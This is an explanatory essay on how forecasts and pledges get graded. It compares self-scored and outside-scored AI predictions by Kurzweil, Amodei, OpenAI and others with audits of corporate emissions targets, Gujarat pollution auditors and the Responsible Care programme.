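A better objection is that the two sides divided the text into predictions differently. Splitting a forecast can lower the forecaster's score, because if one claim fails, every claim that depends on it fails too, but it can also raise the score. Kurzweil counted his forecast about intelligent roads as a single miss. Armstrong's list separated that forecast from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and at least one volunteer marked the forecast false and the remark true.

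A rough calculation suggests that splitting explains only a small part of the gap. Armstrong had 25 more statements than Kurzweil. Even if all 25 were duplicates of failures, removing them would leave about 72 true statements out of 147, or 49%. Counting every "cannot decide" in Kurzweil's favour, without removing any statements, would bring the nine volunteers' score to 54%.

The volunteers may also have been wrong about the facts. They were not experts in every field Kurzweil wrote about, and someone who has never heard of a product may conclude that it does not exist. One reader who tried grading Armstrong's ten forecasts nearly marked one false for this reason, then changed the verdict after following a link Armstrong had provided. Kurzweil knew the technology much better and had even built some of it. As evidence that blind people could carry a pocket-sized reading machine, he cited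 one that his own company sold. That forecast was right, but he had more control over it than over most of the others, and he had a commercial reason to describe his products as successful.

Better-informed volunteers would probably have given Kurzweil a higher score. It is hard to say how much higher, because Armstrong did not show them Kurzweil's evidence and ask them to grade again. Doing so would have helped show whether the gap between their scores and Kurzweil's own came largely from the volunteers' ignorance or from how each side interpreted the wording of the predictions.

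Kurzweil's main defence was that the book specified its forecasts "by decades", so one that came true a year or two late was still essentially correct. But lateness explains very little of the gap. He counted only 12 forecasts as essentially correct, and dropping them would lower his score by eight points, to 78%. The volunteers had also already allowed two extra years.

The defence also becomes less plausible the longer the delay it excuses. If a forecast for 2009 counted as correct when it came true at any time before 2019, it would hardly differ from a forecast for 2019. Kurzweil marked his forecast of intelligent roads as "wrong (about ten years off)", so he did not excuse a delay that long.

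He was more generous to himself about a bet he had made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if, by 2029, a computer passes the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. The two men put up $20,000 and negotiated detailed rules. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would win the money if a computer first passed in 2033, but argued that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because sceptics like Kapor expected it to take centuries, if it happened at all. He has a point that being four years out is much better than being a century out, but his forecast would still be wrong.

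Another weakness of the outside assessment is that the volunteers knew whose forecasts they were grading, so their opinion of Kurzweil may have affected their verdicts. One of Armstrong's readers suggested hiding the author's name and giving some raters reversed versions of the statements, such as "technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the shares of raters who accepted a statement and its opposite added up to more than 100%, the wording would be too loose to score. Nobody seems to have tried this on Kurzweil's forecasts.

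None of these objections comes close to closing the gap on its own, and together they would probably still leave a good part of it. The rest is mostly due to differences in interpretation. Kurzweil often defended a forecast by pointing out that it "does not say" something, such as that all displays would be built into glasses or that cables had already disappeared. He may well be reporting what he meant in 1999, but he wrote these defences after the outcomes were known, when hindsight bias could have affected his memory. The book's readers had only the words, so the volunteers' approach is better for judging whether the forecasts were useful to them.

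### Self-graders who report their misses

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, later graded his own. He is a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. He and his colleagues fixed its predictions in advance, some of them as numbers, but chose only afterwards how to combine the results into their preferred estimate that progress was running at 58–66% of the scenario's pace.

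Grading by pace handles late developments better than Kurzweil's categories do. A development that is behind schedule lowers the figure, and nobody has to decide whether it is close enough to count as "essentially correct". The method works less well for events that either happen or don't.

The creators run a nonprofit whose influence depends on people taking the scenario seriously, so they went against their own interest when they reported that progress was slower than it predicted and preferred the lower of their averages. This makes the result somewhat more believable, though it also helped them in some ways. Progress at two-thirds of an extremely fast pace is still fast enough to support their warnings, and forecasters who admit to being somewhat wrong look more trustworthy.

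The State of AI Report has a longer record. Its lead author, Nathan Benaich, invests in AI start-ups, so he benefits from enthusiasm about the field and from a reputation for understanding it. Each autumn the report makes forecasts for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

That is a miss rate of one in three, compared with Kurzweil's one in 49. The difference doesn't show that Kurzweil was the better forecaster, because the State of AI Report counts late forecasts as misses, whereas Kurzweil counted them separately. The report also publishes only about ten forecasts a year, few enough for readers to remember, while many of Kurzweil's 147 elaborated on each other. But Kurzweil was forecasting ten years ahead, which is much harder than forecasting one year ahead.

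The rules fix the deadline, but the report's authors still decide what counts as a partial. Regrading all the partials as hits, or all as misses, would move the overall score by only about ten points, far less than the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers. But an outsider might also reject some of the hits.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, fixed more of his rules in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he reviews every New Year. Brooks (2020) explains that a forecast can say something will happen "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or both, which creates a window. Others say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He leaves the original dates in place and dates every comment he adds, so readers can tell what he wrote in 2018 from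 what he wrote afterwards.

Brooks is well known for arguing that people expect too much of new technology too soon, so slow progress helps his reputation. Many of his forecasts also come true if nothing changes, much as political parties find it easiest to keep promises to leave things alone. For example, a forecast that a product will arrive no earlier than 2022 is right if the product doesn't arrive before then. Such a forecast can still be valuable if companies are promising the product for 2020. Judging how much credit Brooks deserves requires knowing what other people were predicting in 2018.

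The format also affects any score calculated before all the dates have passed. If the event happens in 2026, a "by 2035" forecast succeeds and a "no earlier than 2035" forecast fails, but neither can get the opposite result before 2035. An interim score will therefore be too low if most of the open forecasts are "no earlier than" forecasts, and too high if most are "by" forecasts. AI companies usually predict that something will happen by a certain date, so an early tally of their forecasts will tend to look too good.

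None of these three records appears to have had an outside assessment like Armstrong's, so nobody knows how large the gap between self-assigned and outside grades would be. All three include misses, which is a good sign, but Kurzweil also published his misses and explained every grade, and he found very few misses. To judge whether a self-grader is strict, a reader would therefore have to check a sample of the hits as well as count the misses.

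### A forecast with little to interpret

In 2023 OpenAI described a forecast about its model GPT-4 that needed almost no interpretation. The company's technical report on the model explains that researchers predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, shortly after training began and without using any results from the run. They had trained much smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a curve to the results:

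L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computing power used in training. The researchers estimated a, b and c from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as C grows, but it never drops below c. When they put GPT-4's computing power into the formula, the predicted loss was very close to the loss GPT-4 reached on OpenAI's own code that was not in its training data.

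Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was accurate. The company said its predictions were almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

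These forecasts can be graded without deciding what a word like "commonly" means, because the prediction and the outcome are both numbers and the test that produces the outcome existed beforehand. But they cover only one model, which OpenAI was training itself, and they do not show whether the company could predict when AI would do a programmer's job.

OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish. Outsiders first learned of the forecasts in the document that reported the results, so they could not tell whether other forecasts had failed. The company did acknowledge that some abilities were hard to predict. It gave the example of a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did well on it.

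OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training large models. To convince outsiders, it would have to publish the whole list before training ended, or give a sealed copy to someone who would open it afterwards.

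## Company leaders' forecasts about AI writing code and doing research

Dario Amodei's forecast about code also contained a number, but unlike OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, it came with no agreed way to measure the outcome. He made it on 10 March 2025 while answering a question about jobs. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

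The first part is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025. In the second, Amodei said only that something "may" happen, so it could hardly turn out wrong. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He was therefore predicting who would write the code, not that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs.

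He did not say whose code he meant or what counted as writing it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "90% of all the code produced", which is the natural reading if he was talking about the world in general. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", so he may have been thinking mainly of his own company.

### Amodei's own verdicts

In September 2025, as the deadline passed, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that some people thought the forecast had been wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

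That qualification matters because many teams can reach 90% while the company as a whole is far below it. Even so, several news articles reported the first answer as true of all of Anthropic.

Amodei was more modest in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, and the 2025 transcript supports him on this. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when more than ten months had passed. This is an ordinary slip, but it helps him by moving the deadline a month or more later.

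### Redwood Research's assessment

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published the most detailed outside score, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, in October 2025. It concluded that the forecast was probably false, even when read charitably as covering only Anthropic's code.

Redwood counted the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning added to a codebase that other employees might use or the company might deploy. It left out code that AI systems generated as training material, and probably also scripts that someone runs once and discards. The rule was lenient in one respect, because it included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of work employees do.

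By this measure, Redwood estimated that AI was writing about 50% of Anthropic's code, although a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If all useful code was counted, including the discarded scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50%. Redwood warned that this broader share was hard to measure and depended heavily on which code counted.

The evidence for these estimates was thin. Redwood relied on Amodei's public remarks, an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference that the share was 90%, and private conversations with other employees. Readers cannot check the conversations, and Redwood had no access to the codebase. The writer also had a small stake in the result because they had predicted that Amodei would be wrong.

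Redwood tried to work out how wrong Amodei had been. If "three to six months" meant that his best guess was about four and a half months, he might have given the event a 65% chance of happening within six. A 65% forecast of something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

Redwood used a different scoring rule, which compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened:

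advantage in bits = log₂(probability from forecaster A ÷ probability from forecaster B)

Redwood interpreted Amodei as having given a missed deadline a 35% chance. The writer guessed that their own forecast had an advantage of "a little over 1 bit" over his, which implies that they had given a missed deadline a slightly more than 70% chance. But neither of them had stated a probability in advance. The writer estimated both after the deadline, when hindsight bias could have affected the estimates.

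### What 90% of the code means for productivity

Redwood guessed that even if AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. One reason is that AI makes it cheap to produce code of little value, which raises the AI share without adding much useful output. Another is that engineers do more than write code. A simplified version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process, shows how much this matters. If AI removes 90% of the time spent writing code and changes nothing else, then:

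speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9w)

Here w is the share of working time that engineers used to spend writing code. If w is 40%, they become about 1.6 times as fast. They become twice as fast only if w reaches about 56%, and ten times as fast only if w is 100%.

One reader disputed Redwood's guess, arguing that the gain should be at least fourfold because engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they merge. Anthropic's own estimates also vary. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up the company's work by perhaps 15–20% overall, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which published the result in June, said the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

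These estimates differ partly because Amodei was describing the overall effect and the staff were describing their own output. Someone can finish four times as many tasks while the company still waits for computing power or for a colleague to review the code. Anthropic reported that human review had become a bottleneck.

### Later figures

People at Anthropic still gave different figures after the deadline. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quoted Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding tool, Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson told her it was 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is more believable, because Cherny works among the tool's heaviest users and was writing none of his own code by hand.

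In its June report, Anthropic finally gave a measured figure with a definition. Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into production code as of May 2026. In a footnote, the company explained that its leaders had estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, and that the measured figure was probably too low, partly because the method for identifying Claude's lines missed some. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number below its leaders' estimates. The Decoder, a technology news site, still put "over 90%" in its headline, although its article gave the measured figure.

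Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase by September 2026, according to an amended filing for the company's planned share sale, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Companies can be sued over false statements in such filings, so this figure deserves more trust than a remark in an interview. But "contributions" may not mean the same as merged lines.

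Other AI developers report somewhat lower shares, though their figures are older. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI had written or co-written a share of OpenAI's code similar to Anthropic's 80%, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. By October, Pichai considered the percentage less relevant and said that Google was tracking productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

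Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. This is a generous measure because it counts code that a person may have mostly written. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both figures are too old to describe late 2026, but they make it very unlikely that AI was writing 90% of all code in September 2025.

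### Right, late or wrong

The table shows whether AI had reached 90% by the end of Amodei's six months, by the end of his twelve months, and in the most recent figures.

| Code counted | September 2025 | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code, written or merged | No | No | Probably not | Wrong |
| Anthropic, all useful code written | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Right or somewhat late |
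| Anthropic, lines merged | No, about 50% | Probably not | Yes, if "contributions" means lines | Late by up to a year |
| Some Anthropic teams, written or merged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |

The first row is closest to what Amodei's audience heard, and the last is closest to his answer to Benioff. The third row seems the fairest test of the forecast for Anthropic. Merged code is what people usually mean by the code a company writes, and Anthropic later chose to measure it. He was wrong about the date on that test, and "absolutely true" described the situation in October 2025 poorly.

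He was right about the direction, and the change was large. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so an Anthropic engineer who planned around the forecast would have been much better prepared than one who expected little to change. Redwood may also have expected the change slightly too soon. It predicted that the forecast would take 9–15 months to come true, a window that closed in June 2026, but Anthropic's measured share was only somewhat above 80% in May.

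Amodei could therefore have reasonably said that the forecast was right but early for Anthropic's merged code, but he claimed that it had already come true. This worried Redwood more than the original error, because Anthropic also wants the public to trust what it says about the dangers of its models. Redwood suggested that Anthropic publish in a system card the share of its merged code written by AI, and explain how it measured that share. Redwood also worried that criticism like its own might discourage executives from making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made clear ones.

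In January 2026 Amodei also forecast that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineers' work from start to finish. This forecast should be easier to grade, because he soon afterwards listed for Patel the milestones he considered separate: writing 90% of the lines of code, writing all of them, doing 90% of engineers' tasks, doing all of today's tasks, and cutting the demand for engineers by 90%. Fewer people would have misunderstood him in March 2025 if he had given that list then.

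### OpenAI's automated research intern

Amodei gave a percentage but did not say whose code it covered. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal for OpenAI itself to create an automated research intern, with no number attached. He called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), an Engadget story reposted by Ammon News.

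"Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance, so Altman would not have been clearly wrong if September had passed without an intern. Others made his statement sound firmer. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company was "tracking toward" the goal, and a later critic wrote that Altman had said OpenAI "would have" an intern by then. A scorer who relied on these accounts would grade a bolder forecast than Altman made.

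"Intern-level" has no standard meaning either. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the promised system as one that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI's definition in September 2026 was less demanding. It covered only well-defined tasks under human direction and did not mention discoveries. But the earlier description is second-hand, so it does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard.

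OpenAI supported its verdict mainly with data on how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that they also had more computing power.

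These figures show that researchers find the agents useful enough to use heavily, but not whether an agent can finish a research task that would take a skilled person a few days, as the definition requires. OpenAI's data on success rates come closer to measuring this. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, excluded cases with an uncertain outcome, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

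An intern can need help, and the definition allows for human direction. The larger problem is that OpenAI did not state in its post what success rate would have counted as reaching the goal. Without that threshold, readers can't tell how close OpenAI came to missing the goal, even if they accept every measurement in the post.

OpenAI qualified its verdict with "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) kept a version of that caveat in its report. Altman dropped it at the company's developer conference on 29 September, saying, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*).

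Outsiders mostly objected to how OpenAI had reached the verdict. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* argued that the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Both criticisms are sound reasons to doubt the evidence, but neither publication tested the agents, so neither provides a competing score.

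There are reasons to think OpenAI reached the goal as it defined it. In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is not an independent judge, but his comparison is at least close to what most people would understand by "intern-level".

Another reason comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which has no interest in flattering its competitor OpenAI but does have an interest in showing that AI can do research. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined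 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, on a well-defined research task that would take a skilled person at least several days.

OpenAI's verdict is therefore plausible, but mainly because its definition is fairly easy to meet. The company can still set a clearer test for its second goal, the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028. OpenAI says this system will work "under human supervision" to advance the field, whereas Bellan's article called it "fully automated". OpenAI could resolve the difference now by publishing a set of research problems, the success rate it is aiming for and the amount of human help it will allow.

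### Reviews of many forecasts at once

Jessica Taylor grades a collection of AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she evaluated 12 predictions about 2025 by executives, researchers and commentators, including one of her own. She judged one correct and one partially correct, and gave the other ten some version of "false".

Nine of those ten predictions overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle, which she marked false because she had underestimated progress. The only fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, who said that no system would solve more than four of a fixed list of tasks by the end of 2025.

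Taylor graded Amodei's forecast "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. This argument is weaker than Redwood's. Amodei had predicted how much of the code AI would write, so counting lines is a natural way to check his forecast, even if it is a poor measure of productivity. Redwood counted lines and still found that Amodei had missed the date. The two outside scorers reached the same verdict for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

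Taylor also held forecasters to their deadlines. One had predicted that an open model would match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about as well in the fourth quarter, so she marked the prediction "False, but close".

The share of forecasts in Taylor's collection that were too optimistic, nine in twelve, can't be generalized to all forecasts about AI. She calls the collection a convenience sample and says that she prefers specific predictions about the near future. She also acknowledges that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

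This effect can make a well-calibrated group look unreliable. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will reach some milestone, their guesses are spread evenly over the next ten years, and it happens after five. The group's average guess is exactly right. But if only the ten people who expect the milestone within a year announce their guesses, a reviewer will find ten public forecasts, all of them too early.

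The effect matters less for judging one person. Amodei's forecast missed its date for Anthropic's merged code, whatever other people predicted. But to judge whether company leaders in general exaggerate, a reviewer would need all of their forecasts, including the cautious and forgotten ones. One of Taylor's readers suggested using software to gather and grade every testable prediction by about 100 prominent commentators on AI. That would prevent the grader from picking memorable examples, though it would still miss people who expected little to happen and never wrote it down.

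## What audits of corporate environmental pledges found

No one has a complete list of what AI company leaders have predicted or promised. Researchers who study corporate environmental pledges have better records, because thousands of companies report their climate targets on the same questionnaire every year and many factories have to report their pollution. These researchers can find out what happened to pledges that companies stopped mentioning. In a few cases they have also checked an auditor's figures by measuring pollution from the same chimney again.

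### Targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what happened to corporate emissions targets due in 2020. The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies each year about their targets and progress. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

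Of the 1,041 companies with such targets, 633 met them and 88 missed them. The other 320 had not met their targets when they stopped reporting on them, before the final results were due, although they still answered CDP's other questions. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". For example, the airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

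The success rate depends heavily on what a scorer does with the 320 companies.

| Treatment of dropped targets | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 ÷ 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as missed | 633 ÷ 1,041 | 61% |
| Estimate how many companies would have succeeded | 751 ÷ 1,041 | 72% |

The last row comes from a check that is rarely possible for other kinds of pledge. Some of the 320 companies had promised to cut their total emissions by a set percentage and still disclosed their 2020 emissions. Jiang and colleagues compared the promised cuts with those emissions and found that 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320, about 202 companies dropped a target they would have missed, more than twice the 88 that reported missing one.

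The other 118 or so dropped targets would have succeeded, and some companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. On this estimate, counting every dropped target as broken therefore overstates the failure rate by about 11 percentage points, while leaving them all out understates it by about 16. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020 itself.

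These figures have some weaknesses. A company that met one target counts as a success if it dropped another, but as a failure if it missed another. The 633 successes are also self-scores, because CDP relies on what companies tell it. Jiang and colleagues compared the self-scores with how much companies had cut emissions through measures such as renewable energy, and found that those reporting a miss had cut less. This makes the self-scores more believable as a group, but any one of them could still be wrong.

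Companies dropped their targets more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it publicly. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report successes less reliably. If the first explanation is right, stricter disclosure rules could make companies' records look better unless the rules also require companies to report the targets they abandon.

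### What happened to companies that missed

Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only three of the 88 companies that missed, and none of the 320 disappearances. Share prices did not react significantly when the results came out. Companies that missed did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, more negative coverage or lower environmental ratings than those that succeeded, although one rating agency did mark down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings.

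The companies did little to publicize their failures. Twelve issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the reports that didn't acknowledge it would have had to compare the target with the emissions figures to find out.

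All three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected in the days around the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused either outcome, but they fit a worrying pattern in which journalists rely on companies to report their own failures and the most candid companies are punished.

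Outsiders also make mistakes. Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, swapped two of the study's numbers and reported that 88 companies had hit their targets and 633 had failed.

### Auditors who work for the plants they inspect

Outside audits are a possible remedy for unreliable self-scores. The Indian state of Gujarat has required them for its more polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the state regulator.

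The rules included sensible safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so a firm known for leniency could expect more business. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

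Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
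2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

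The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of their readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings were. The auditors also reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

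For all the air and water pollutants they compared, the next table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from their estimates.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors working under it still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

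Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's reports under the two systems, because better auditors may have signed up for the better-paid work, which would make the new rules look more effective than they were. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. All these auditors were outsiders with the same training and equipment, but the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

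More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The effect came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator ordered or threatened to shut down more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half.

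The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show the effect of changing only who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues doubted that single changes would work well. Higher pay without rechecks, for example, would leave an auditor free to keep the money and file the same report. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect of their own. However, they began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

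The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the staff who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors. The regulator was still convinced enough to change its rules. In 2015 it began to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also adopted fees set in advance. J-PAL is the experimenters' research network and 3ie helped to fund the study, so both have an interest in reporting that it was influential.

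### Responsible Care

Unlike Gujarat's plants, which were under legal orders, the American chemical industry made a voluntary pledge. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry fell, and in 1989 its main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

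*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that each company in the programme assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much, so a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

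King and Lenox then checked whether members had become cleaner. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. Because large plants naturally emit more, they compared each plant with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and industry

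Companies that joined were dirtier than others by this measure. After the programme began, they improved no faster than companies outside it, and in some analyses more slowly. Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A typical member could therefore have truthfully reported large reductions, but these were not evidence that the pledge was working, because non-members had made them too. Companies rarely include this kind of comparison when they score themselves.

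Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized the study in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They pointed out that companies choose whether to join, and those that do may find it unusually hard to cut pollution. They also objected that plants inconsistently reported the changes in output that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter the change on the government's form as 0.8, 8 or 80.

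To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. They used such reasons to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They still found that membership did not reduce pollution on average, and in several of their analyses it increased pollution.

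The industry replied that critics were judging an outdated programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the vice president of Responsible Care said that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. He also mentioned a mandatory security programme with outside verification, and recognition of Responsible Care at that year's world summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg. The recognition is weak evidence because the summit had not measured companies' emissions, but his other points were fair. King and Lenox had argued that the programme needed "informed outsiders", and the industry was now bringing some in.

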